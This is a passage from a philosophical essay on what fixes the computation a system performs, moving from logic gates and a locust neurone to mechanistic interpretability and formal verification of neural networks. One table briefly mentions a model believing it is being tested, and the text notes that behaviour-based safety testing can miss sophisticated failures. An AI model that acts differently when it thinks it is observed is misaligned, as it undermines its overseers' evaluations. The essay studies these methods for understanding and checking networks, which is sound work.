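Tucker thinks it is harder to explain this if functions also determine what a system actually computes. Piccinini suggested to him that we should group a faulty device's voltages into digits as its function demands, and then read off its inputs and outputs. Suppose that working devices treat voltages up to 3 volts as 0 and voltages above 5 as 1, and that they should output 0 when both inputs are 1. A faulty device responds to all voltages up to 6 volts in the same way. Given two inputs of 6 volts, it outputs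 3 volts. By Piccinini's method, it has gone from 1, 1 to 0, as it should. But the device is faulty precisely because it responds to 6 volts as it does to 3. Tucker says that it has gone from 0, 0 to 0, which seems a better description of what went wrong.

The example is a problem for anyone who uses function to group the states of a broken system, which may include Fresco and colleagues. They say that a plankton miscomputes if it swims upward in darkness, but this doesn't settle what it computes when it does so. The example is less of a problem for Shagrir. In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, an earlier draft, Tucker grants that the causal connections that partly fix content seem better suited than functions to determine what a system actually computes. He rejects content mainly because it adds complexity. Theories of content need facts about a system's internal organization anyway, and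 he thinks those facts are enough for computation.

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, rejects the argument's starting point. He holds that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, and that a theory of computation should make sense of those. But whatever we call the fault, an engineer repairing the device would still want to know that it treats 6 volts and 3 volts alike.

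AND is harder to distinguish from OR by internal facts alone. Tucker accepts that his theory doesn't distinguish them and calls this "a feature, not a bug". Marcin Miłkowski, commenting on the draft, said that the surrounding circuit might show that a gate is really an OR gate, for instance because treating it as one makes the whole chip easier to explain. Tucker replied that the labels "AND" and "OR" are notational variants of one computation. He would presumably say the same of Shagrir's gate S, and Egan could agree. He would also say that a three-level gate computes over three digits, even if the machine around it uses only two.

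Piccinini's comment on the draft raises a deeper problem. There are indefinitely many ways to group a device's exact physical states, and he asked which grouping is the actual one if we can't appeal to anything outside the device. Tucker's criterion, what the outputs are sensitive to, works well for idealized gates. But in a real circuit, every small change in voltage has some small effect, so we also need to know which effects are big enough to count. The obvious way to find out is to see how the next component responds to them, but that component is outside the gate.

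Tucker's theory also implies that solar systems compute. For readers who can't accept this, he offers a compromise in which outside facts determine whether a system computes but not which computation it performs.

In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), Rescorla denies that computation is purely formal manipulation and argues that what a string represents can make a causal difference to what a machine does. Tucker replies that content could influence a computation without being part of its computational description, just as a thought can influence what neurones do without being part of a neural description. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, also separate content's causal influence from its place in a computational description. Many philosophers reason that because computations aren't sensitive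 to content, content has no causal relevance. Harbecke and Shagrir use the fact that one physical state can realize several formal structures to argue that this doesn't follow. If they are right, people can defend the view that their beliefs affect what they do without accepting the semantic view of computation.

### How scientists chose for the locust

Research on the locust's collision-detecting neurone shows how researchers handle a choice like this. Its firing rate rises as an object approaches, peaks when the object's image reaches a certain size on the retina, and then falls. The neurone has an excitatory input that reflects how fast the image is expanding (angular velocity, θ′) and an inhibitory input that reflects how large the image is (angular size, θ).

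Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues first considered whether the neurone adds these inputs or multiplies them. As Fresco and colleagues recount in *The indeterminacy of computation*, no additive combination fitted the recorded firing rates. *Memristor-based biomimetic compound eye for real-time collision detection*, which describes an artificial version of the system, gives a formula that does fit:

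firing rate = θ′ × e^(−αθ)

Here α is a constant. While the object is far away, θ is small and the growing velocity raises the rate. As the object gets close, the second factor shrinks faster than the velocity grows, and the rate falls.

Gabbiani's group then looked for the mechanism and found evidence that the neurone's input branches compress the velocity signal logarithmically, that the signals then combine, and that the region where its spikes start applies an approximate exponential. In terms of the formula, the place where the signals meet computes log θ′ − αθ, and the exponential turns this into θ′ × e^(−αθ). *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* also explains the neurone's known responses by multiplication but, judging by its title, attributes the effect to the networks that feed the cell.

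The recordings ruled out addition for the neurone as a whole, but the place where the signals meet can still be described as either adding or multiplying. Fresco and colleagues say that the neighbouring structures "tap off" the multiplication. They speculate that in another task, such as responding to objects that move away, other structures might tap off addition.

The researchers found the mechanism by looking only at neighbouring parts of the same cell, which is the sort of evidence Piccinini recommends. Fresco and colleagues admit that the problem can return if those parts are indeterminate too, and that scientists may then be able to say only what one part computes relative to what another computes. Even the whole neurone multiplies only if we measure velocities and firing rates on ordinary scales. If we recorded their logarithms instead, the same data would show subtraction.

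Gabbiani's group also needed to know that the inputs track the size and velocity of an image. Shagrir could call this content, since the neurone's firing signals that something is about to hit the locust, while Egan could call it an ecological fact. The experiments don't favour either description, because they required only that the firing rates vary with these quantities in a certain way. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022) argue that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out a computation. The locust case supports this, but a method can be good for choosing a computation without explaining what makes the choice correct.

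### Separating content from use

To test whether content fixes what a system computes, we need cases in which content would group the system's states one way and everything else would group them another. Suppose we put Shagrir's sensor, whose low and middle voltages represent apples and whose high voltage represents oranges, in a sorting machine that treats middle voltages like high ones. The threshold falls between middle and high if we group the voltages by content, but between low and middle if we group them by the machine's responses. We should use the responses to predict which bin a piece of fruit will end up in, but we can use content to judge that some apples have gone into the wrong bin.

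That favours Shagrir's opponents, at least where the aim is to explain what a machine does. But he could reply that if the machine always treats the middle voltage as a sign of oranges, then it represents oranges. Whether he is right depends on the theory of content. If a state represents whatever normally causes it, its content can differ from its use, and the sorting machine is a real test of the two views. If content is defined by use or function, the two can't differ so easily, and the remaining dispute is mostly about which explains the other.

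The best evidence for the semantic view would be two circuits with the same wiring, function and effects on the rest of the system but different content, if scientists had to attribute different computations to them to explain what each one does. None of the examples so far meets these conditions. The arm's two wirings differ in their causes and effects, the marshaller's two workplaces differ in how pilots respond, and the plankton's two situations differ in what helps it survive.

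## Whether a neural network's working parts can be found without assigning meaning

The inputs and outputs of Shagrir's gates are easy to identify, so the only question is how to group their voltages. With a brain, neuroscientists have to work out what the vehicles are before asking which computation it performs. These might be the firing rates of single cells, the exact timing of spikes, or patterns across thousands of cells. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that neuroscientists can find the vehicles only by assuming what they represent.

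Experimenters usually look for a neural signal that correlates with something they can vary or measure, such as the onset of a cue. They provisionally take the signal to represent that thing, propose a computation, and then revise their choice of signal, its content and the computation together. They may start with one cell's firing rate and end with a pattern across a whole population. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe the tissue in purely causal terms. But Egan is a realist about vehicles, the physical states that carry content, and they think it arbitrary for her to exclude from the theory the assumptions about content that scientists need to find those vehicles.

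In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that a cue or a feature of a stimulus is an experimental variable. Its relation to the neural signal is usually causal and belongs in the theory. Such variables help determine content, but in her view they aren't content. A provisional guess about content may help a theorist find the vehicles, but it doesn't follow that the vehicles have that content essentially.

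Egan is right that the role of content in discovering vehicles proves little about what makes them vehicles. Prospectors have found copper by looking for plants that tolerate it, but the plants aren't part of what makes a metal copper. Chemists, however, can also test for copper without the plants. Mace and Roskies can fairly ask for a similar test for vehicles, one that distinguishes correct from incorrect divisions of the brain without using content. Nobody can measure or alter a living brain finely enough to test every possible division. Researchers can do much better with artificial neural networks, because they can record and change any number in them.

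### A network that compares two pairs

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses the network's algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that algorithm afterwards.

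Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose an account of what makes such a claim true. They illustrate it with a psychology task in which someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs have the same relation, either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, because both pairs are mismatched. The answer is no for two diamonds and two different faces.

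The obvious algorithm has three steps. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the answer, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match.

Geiger and colleagues also build a small network by hand. It has four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, which are each 0 or 1 here. The first layer has four neurons:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄) and *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

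The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the gap between the first two inputs; call it *p*. The sum *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the gap between the last two; call it *q*. The second layer works out ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output neuron weights the first two by 1 and the last two by −0.99, which gives:

output = ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no.

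| Inputs | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | Total before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

To show that the network implements the three-step algorithm, we need a mapping between them. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ together correspond to B₁, which is 1 when they are equal. Let *h*₃ and *h*₄ correspond to B₂ in the same way, and let an output of 0 correspond to C = 1. The second layer has no counterpart because the algorithm omits that level of detail.

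Right answers alone don't establish the claim, since many algorithms give the same answers. Geiger and colleagues also require interventions to match. A causal abstraction is a mapping from a detailed causal model to a simpler one under which interventions on both have matching effects. In symbols:

τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network, and ω(*i*) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. "Run" gives all the resulting values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting values should give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm.

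The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets part of a network to the value it would have had on a different input. Suppose the input is 0, 0, 0, 1, so the answer is no. We first run the network on 0, 0, 1, 1, which gives *h*₃ and *h*₄ a value of 0. We then run the original input again while holding *h*₃ and *h*₄ at 0. The output falls from 0.01 to 0, which means yes. The matching change to the algorithm sets B₂ to 1. B₁ is already 1, so C becomes 1, which also means yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

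This procedure can be carried out without assigning content to anything. The swaps would have the same results whether the inputs stood for shapes, faces or nothing at all.

### A circuit with a part missing

In the hand-built network, each step of the algorithm has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues also describe a binary circuit in which this isn't so. Gate D₁ checks whether the first two inputs match. Gate D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. The circuit always gives the right answer, but it has no separate variable for the second pair.

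Someone determined to find the three-step algorithm can still do so. D₁ gives the result for the first pair, and D₂ records whether the two pairs have the same result. We can therefore work out B₂, the result for the second pair, which is 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal.

We can even imitate interventions on the algorithm. To imitate setting B₁ to 0, we set D₁ to 0 and replace D₂ with a gate that outputs 1 when the last two inputs differ. The circuit then gives the same output as the three-step algorithm with B₁ set to 0. Every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart like this, so the rewired circuit implements the algorithm under a permissive definition.

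That seems wrong, because the intervention installs a gate that does something the circuit never did. If we may only change the values of existing parts, without replacing them, the circuit no longer qualifies. Either B₁ or B₂ would have to correspond to D₁ alone, but both variables affect the answer and D₁ doesn't, because nothing in the circuit uses its result. This rule excludes the rewired circuit without saying what any of its states represent.

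Geiger and colleagues don't adopt the rule. They are inclined to say that the rewired circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, and that we are reluctant to say so because the claim wouldn't be a good explanation. One reason to be this permissive comes from earlier work, in which Geiger and others trained a network on the same task and couldn't find the intermediate steps in any set of its neurons. They found the steps only after rotating a layer's activity, which means replacing the neurons' values with certain weighted sums of those values. An account of implementation that ruled out all such translations would exclude many trained networks.

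### Any algorithm in any network

Once we allow some translation, we have to say how much. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit the notion becomes empty. Their theorem concerns translations that can mix up a layer's activity in any way at all, provided that we can reverse the mixing. It makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
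- Each layer keeps enough information to identify the exact input.
- For each layer and each possible output, some state of the layer would produce that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least as far as we can tell from interchange interventions. The second and third assumptions make this possible. Because a layer's state identifies the input, a complicated enough translation can use that state to recover the value any variable in any algorithm would have had. And because every output has some state that leads to it, the translation can map each swapped combination of values to a state that produces the output the algorithm requires.

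The result revives the worry behind Putnam's and Searle's arguments, and Chalmers's defence doesn't answer it. Chalmers required each part of a computation to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, but here the translation scrambles a whole layer's values together before dividing them into parts. The altered runs also come out right, so we can't object that the mapping only reproduces what actually happened.

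Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such translations by training. They began with a small three-layer network that was over 99% accurate on the same/different task. With linear translations, which use only weighted sums, the three-step algorithm fitted the early layers well but the third layer much less well. This seemed to show where the network made the separate comparisons. With non-linear translations, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated a location. They then applied their most complex translation to an untrained network with random weights and still reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a task with two possible answers.

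The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read a sentence that introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, and stops after "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". A simple algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear translations fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

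An untrained model has no method for working out who received a mango, so the ability must come from the translation. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can already do the task. A perfect score on interchange interventions therefore isn't enough to show that a network uses a given algorithm.

The experiments also give some reassurance, because the artificial fits are fragile. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that the translation hadn't been trained on. None of the translations tested made the first network fit an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step, and accuracy stayed at around 50%. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their translations weren't powerful enough, since the theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, not that it can be learned.

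### Counting the explanations of one network

Trouble can arise even without unrestricted translation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They used no scrambling, and listed all the network's possible explanations.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

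Some of this is ordinary redundancy. A person can live with either kidney, but that doesn't make it unclear how kidneys filter blood. Similarly, the same algorithm in two places is one answer to the question of which computation the network performs, although Méloux and colleagues count it as two incompatible explanations.

The many interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss. They differ in how they group activation values into 0s and 1s, because Méloux and colleagues ignored differences that come only from swapping 0 and 1, which can turn AND into OR. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we put the threshold between 0 and 1, the neuron computes OR, and if we put it between 1 and 2, it computes AND. The rest of the circuit rules out some groupings but usually leaves many. Shagrir invented his three-level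 gates to show that one device could fit two inequivalent descriptions, and here ordinary training produced circuits with the same property.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity. Large models learn many tasks, so the same effect might reduce their number of explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

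They doubt that we can single out one explanation by its simplicity, since it would be odd to reject a rival for using one extra neuron. They also ask whether we need a single explanation at all. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets her do so. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses.

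### Weighted sums

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear translations, and the way neurons work gives a good reason to do so. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer before it, so it can directly pick up a variable that is a weighted sum of that activity. If we can recover a variable only with a complicated non-linear formula, there may be nothing in the network that can use it.

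The Pythia experiments support the restriction. A useful test should give a better score to a model that has learned the task than to one that hasn't. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear translation fitted the model almost perfectly before, during and after this, whereas the linear translation's fit improved roughly as the model did.

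But Sutter and colleagues suspect that even linear translations can learn part of the task, because they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A researcher who allowed only linear translations could also miss information that a network stores in other ways. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Róbert Csordás and others on small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a pattern of activity gives a symbol, and its size gives the symbol's position in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that is stored non-linearly, so linearity is a sensible working assumption for those models. It is still an assumption about how particular networks happen to work, and Sutter and colleagues say that they can't formally justify their inclination to believe it.

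### Inputs nobody has tried

A less technical restriction is to accept a mapping only if it still holds on new inputs. This would have ruled out the Pythia translations that failed on unfamiliar names. Geiger and colleagues think we doubt strange implementations largely because they give us no reason to expect the mapping to hold on new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm, we expect her to manage shapes and arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. If we can read the algorithm into her brain only through an elaborate translation, we have no reason to expect this.

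The hand-built network shows why the choice of inputs matters. It gives the right answer for every combination of 0s and 1s, but the wrong answer for 0, 200, 0, 1. Both pairs are mismatched, so it should answer yes. But the gaps are 200 and 1, so the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means no. The network answers no whenever one gap is more than 199 times the other.

So we can say that the network compares relations but makes mistakes with some large numbers, or that it correctly follows the rule about 199 on every input. We prefer the first description because we know what the network is for, just as we know that a faulty calculator is for adding. Geiger and colleagues add that simpler algorithms may be better for predicting what a system will do next. That would be a reason, independent of purpose, to prefer the first description, though it would mispredict this network's output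 for 0, 200, 0, 1.

Testing on new inputs requires someone to decide which inputs belong to the task, and meaning guides that decision. Geiger and colleagues mention a model whose task is to output whether a price lies between two numbers. Only someone who understands the question can see that changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira shouldn't matter. But once the researcher has chosen the inputs, she can list them as strings and report that the mapping holds for all of them, and whether her report is true doesn't depend on what the strings mean. This fits Egan's distinction between how a theorist finds something and what her theory claims.

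In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the more ambitious claim that a network that generalizes contains a single explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers' explanations can match or miss. They describe this built-in explanation as computation over representations, but they measure the match without referring to content, by comparing an explanation's intermediate values with the network's activity, layer by layer. An exact copy of the network would match perfectly and explain nothing, so they also want explanations to be compact. If several compact explanations fit about equally well, the problem that Méloux and colleagues found may come back.

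### Neurons as natural parts

Another possibility is that researchers should look at the parts networks already have, most obviously individual neurons. Functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer's activity before that step would change the network's behavior. This makes neurons special for a reason unrelated to meaning.

For some years most researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to study. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network, but not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things; one in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large stock. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*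 (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the activity can also be divided up in other ways, so these features leave open which parts are the network's own.

In 2026, opinion began to shift back toward neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons allow descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the famous examples of tangled neurons had misled the field. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these half-neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures turn out to have grown from a single starting point. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy",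 then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

These figures depend partly on judgements about meaning. Cammarata admits that the share varies with what counts as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. But that is a judgement about how easily people can describe a neuron, which is the same part of the network however they count.

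Describing a part by its meaning sometimes obscures what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which appears in the name of the program, John the Ripper, and is the name of the evangelist. Using this approach, the study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Calling concepts "unrelated" is again a judgement about meaning, but we can state what this neuron does by naming a string of letters.

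In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first characterize a neuron by its computational function, meaning what drives it and what later neurons do with its output. They consider only afterwards whether the texts that activate it are similar in meaning. In a newer Qwen model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, though some do have several.

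inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and allowed the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to read a large model neuron by neuron. It doesn't count against treating neurons as real parts, since a cathedral has more stones than a cottage.

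A better reason for caution is that an algorithm's variables needn't line up with single neurons. Even the hand-built network uses two neurons for each comparison, and the trained one's comparisons appeared only after a rotation. If we counted only neurons as parts, we would have to deny that the trained network implements the three-step algorithm, even though swapping its rotated variables has the effects the algorithm predicts. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller parts. They also warn that evidence that a part matters doesn't show what it does. When researchers remove some components from a language model, later ones may partly compensate, so the effect isn't due to the missing part alone.

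Knowing the parts doesn't determine how to group their activity either. Méloux and colleagues used neurons as the parts throughout and still found hundreds of interpretations for the average circuit.

### Letting content choose

Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla would use content to choose among the remaining mappings, and Geiger and colleagues mention this as an option. This is difficult because the rival algorithms in the theorem and in the XOR network agree on every input and output. We can be most confident about the content of the inputs and outputs, but it can't distinguish between these algorithms, so the choice would have to depend on the content of the states in between.

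We would then need to know how those states get their content. Geiger and colleagues suggest that it comes from the states' causal role. If the inputs stand for faces, *h*₃ and *h*₄ together represent whether two faces have the same expression, because they play the causal role of B₂. On this view the algorithm fixes the content, so the content can't select the algorithm.

We could instead suppose that a state represents whatever it correlates with. The theorem assumes that each layer keeps all the information in the input, so if we allow patterns of any complexity, some pattern in the layer will correlate with anything we could work out from the input. In the rewired circuit, for example, whether D₁ and D₂ are equal correlates perfectly with whether the second pair match. It would be strange to say that the circuit represents this, because nothing in it compares D₁ with D₂. Jacqueline Harding's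 criteria for representation, which Geiger and colleagues adopt, avoid this result by requiring a system to use the information. But whether the circuit uses it is a causal question, and the answer excludes the mapping without appealing to content.

A network's training history might provide a better constraint. Training strengthens some connections because they reduce errors, much as evolution preserves traits because they help animals survive. This could give an internal state the function of tracking one thing rather than another. Piccinini's supporters could also appeal to this history, though, by saying that training gives the state a function and leaving open whether it also gives the state content.

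The restrictions that don't mention content are therefore more useful. A researcher can require a mapping to use neurons or weighted sums of them, to hold on inputs that weren't used to find it, and to fit the trained network much better than the same network with random weights. Together these requirements exclude the artificial fits that Sutter and colleagues produced in untrained models. Several groupings of a neuron's activity may still pass every test, and then there may be no further fact that makes one of them correct. Shagrir accepts something similar for systems whose internal states have no content.

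Mace and Roskies are still right about how the search begins. Geiger's team looked for two separate comparisons in the trained network because they understood the task, and Méloux and colleagues note that nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. A researcher who saw only lists of numbers, without knowing that some of them stood for matching objects, might never think to look for B₁ and B₂. But if she were given the mapping, she could check it by swapping activations and comparing the outputs.

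## Safety claims stated over a network's inputs, outputs and weights

Someone who wants to know whether a network is safe may not need to know which algorithm it runs. A carmaker might settle for a proof that its network always signals for the brakes under certain conditions. Safety claims about networks fall roughly into four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Input-output | For every sensor reading in a given range, the output is positive. |
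| Intervention | Removing a certain part lowers the network's accuracy from 99% to 60%. |
| Algorithm | The network finds the largest number in a list by giving it the most weight and then copying it. |
| Representation | A certain state represents a pedestrian, or the model believes that someone is testing it. |

Researchers can already prove some input-output claims and measure many intervention claims, and they can do both without deciding what any internal state represents.

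### Proving a bound

Verifying a network means proving that its output has some property for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behaviour alone, such as asking people to provoke bad answers, can miss sophisticated failures.

Here is a network small enough to verify by hand:

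*f* = 2·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₂)

Suppose that *x*₁ is within 0.05 of 1 and *x*₂ is within 0.05 of 0.5. We can't try every such input, because there are infinitely many, but interval arithmetic covers them all at once by tracking the smallest and largest value that each step could produce:

1. *x*₁ lies between 0.95 and 1.05, and *x*₂ between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and at most 1.05 − 0.45 = 0.60.
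3. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the first term of *f* lies between 0.80 and 1.20, and ReLU(*x*₂) lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
4. *f* is therefore at least 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 and at most 1.20 − 0.45 = 0.75.

So *f* is positive for every input in the set. If we let each input vary by 0.15 instead, the claim is false, because *f* is −0.25 when *x*₁ = 0.85 and *x*₂ = 0.65.

Interval arithmetic often gives looser bounds than necessary because it treats each occurrence of an input as if it could vary independently. Suppose the second term of *f* had a plus sign. The method would then give a lower bound of 1.25, by taking *x*₂ to be 0.55 in the first term and 0.45 in the second. The true minimum is 1.35. Splitting the range of *x*₂ at 0.5 and bounding each half separately raises the lower bound to 1.30. The best verifiers also split problems in this way, and they track how each value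 depends on the inputs.

### What a positive output means

The proof doesn't depend on what a positive output means. It guarantees that, for every input in the set, the car brakes if positive outputs apply the brakes and doesn't brake if they release them. Similarly, the gate that fits both AND and OR has the same voltage table whichever voltage we label 1.

Engineers do use opposite conventions for reading a network's outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five outputs, and the system follows the lowest, whereas image classifiers usually follow the highest. An engineer who mixed up the two conventions could prove a true theorem about the outputs and draw the wrong conclusion about the aircraft.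 The report doesn't discuss what this implies about meaning, but it seems to follow that a proof about outputs becomes a claim about safety only when we add a fact about how something outside the network uses those outputs.

As with the arm and its touch sensors, that fact may be purely causal. The harm depends on what the car does, so it seems enough to say that positive outputs apply the brakes. A purely causal description is much less plausible for a chatbot, since whether an answer is dangerous medical advice depends on what its words mean to the reader. But this is the meaning words have in a public language, which doesn't require any state inside the network to have content.

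The proof treats patterns of bits on a chip as numbers, so a sceptic might object that it already interprets the network. Such interpretations can differ, as Rescorla's machines show by printing the same numerals in base ten and base thirteen. But the theorem could be restated without numbers, as a claim about which bits the chip produces for each pattern in the input set, because the usual format records a number's sign in one bit. That version would be very long, whereas arithmetic makes the proof short. So the claim may need what Egan calls mathematical content, at least for convenience, but it needs no distal content inside the network.

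Most verifiers also idealize the arithmetic by treating numbers as exact, while chips round them. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of a problem's constraints. Ladner and colleagues point out that one program could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers would count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's inputs to meet the constraints exactly. In the braking example, the margin of 0.25 is far larger than any rounding error.

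### What verifiers can do in 2026

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

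Ladner and colleagues give results for each set of problems. These are some of the winner's:

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Road-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |
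| Image classification (ResNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |

When researchers first tackled the ACAS Xu problems, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGGNet16 problems include some in which only a single pixel may vary. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller, but they contain more kinds of non-linear operation, which are harder to bound. (ACT, a program that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, and they warn that this set may therefore fail to expose a verifier that reports false proofs.)

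Verifiers can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN received one. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every verifier to output a proof when it reports that a property holds.

No verifier can yet handle a leading language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that current methods don't scale to a whole language model, so they verify one layer at a time. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, may have got furthest with a complete model. They tested GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on 50 prompts, and let the numbers that encode each prompt vary slightly. In 45 cases they could certify that the model's chosen next token (a word or word fragment) still scored higher than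 the other 19 most likely candidates. When they compared it with the whole vocabulary, they could certify this in only 20 cases.

Those variations were at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one changed word. The bounds are also weaker than the interval proof above because they rely on an error estimate that Zhang and colleagues obtained by sampling and then doubled for safety.

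Checking every possible text is also infeasible. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that can only supply inputs and read outputs has to try all of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification has to focus on sets of inputs we can describe by rules, such as all strings that fit a simple grammar.

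### Choosing what to prove

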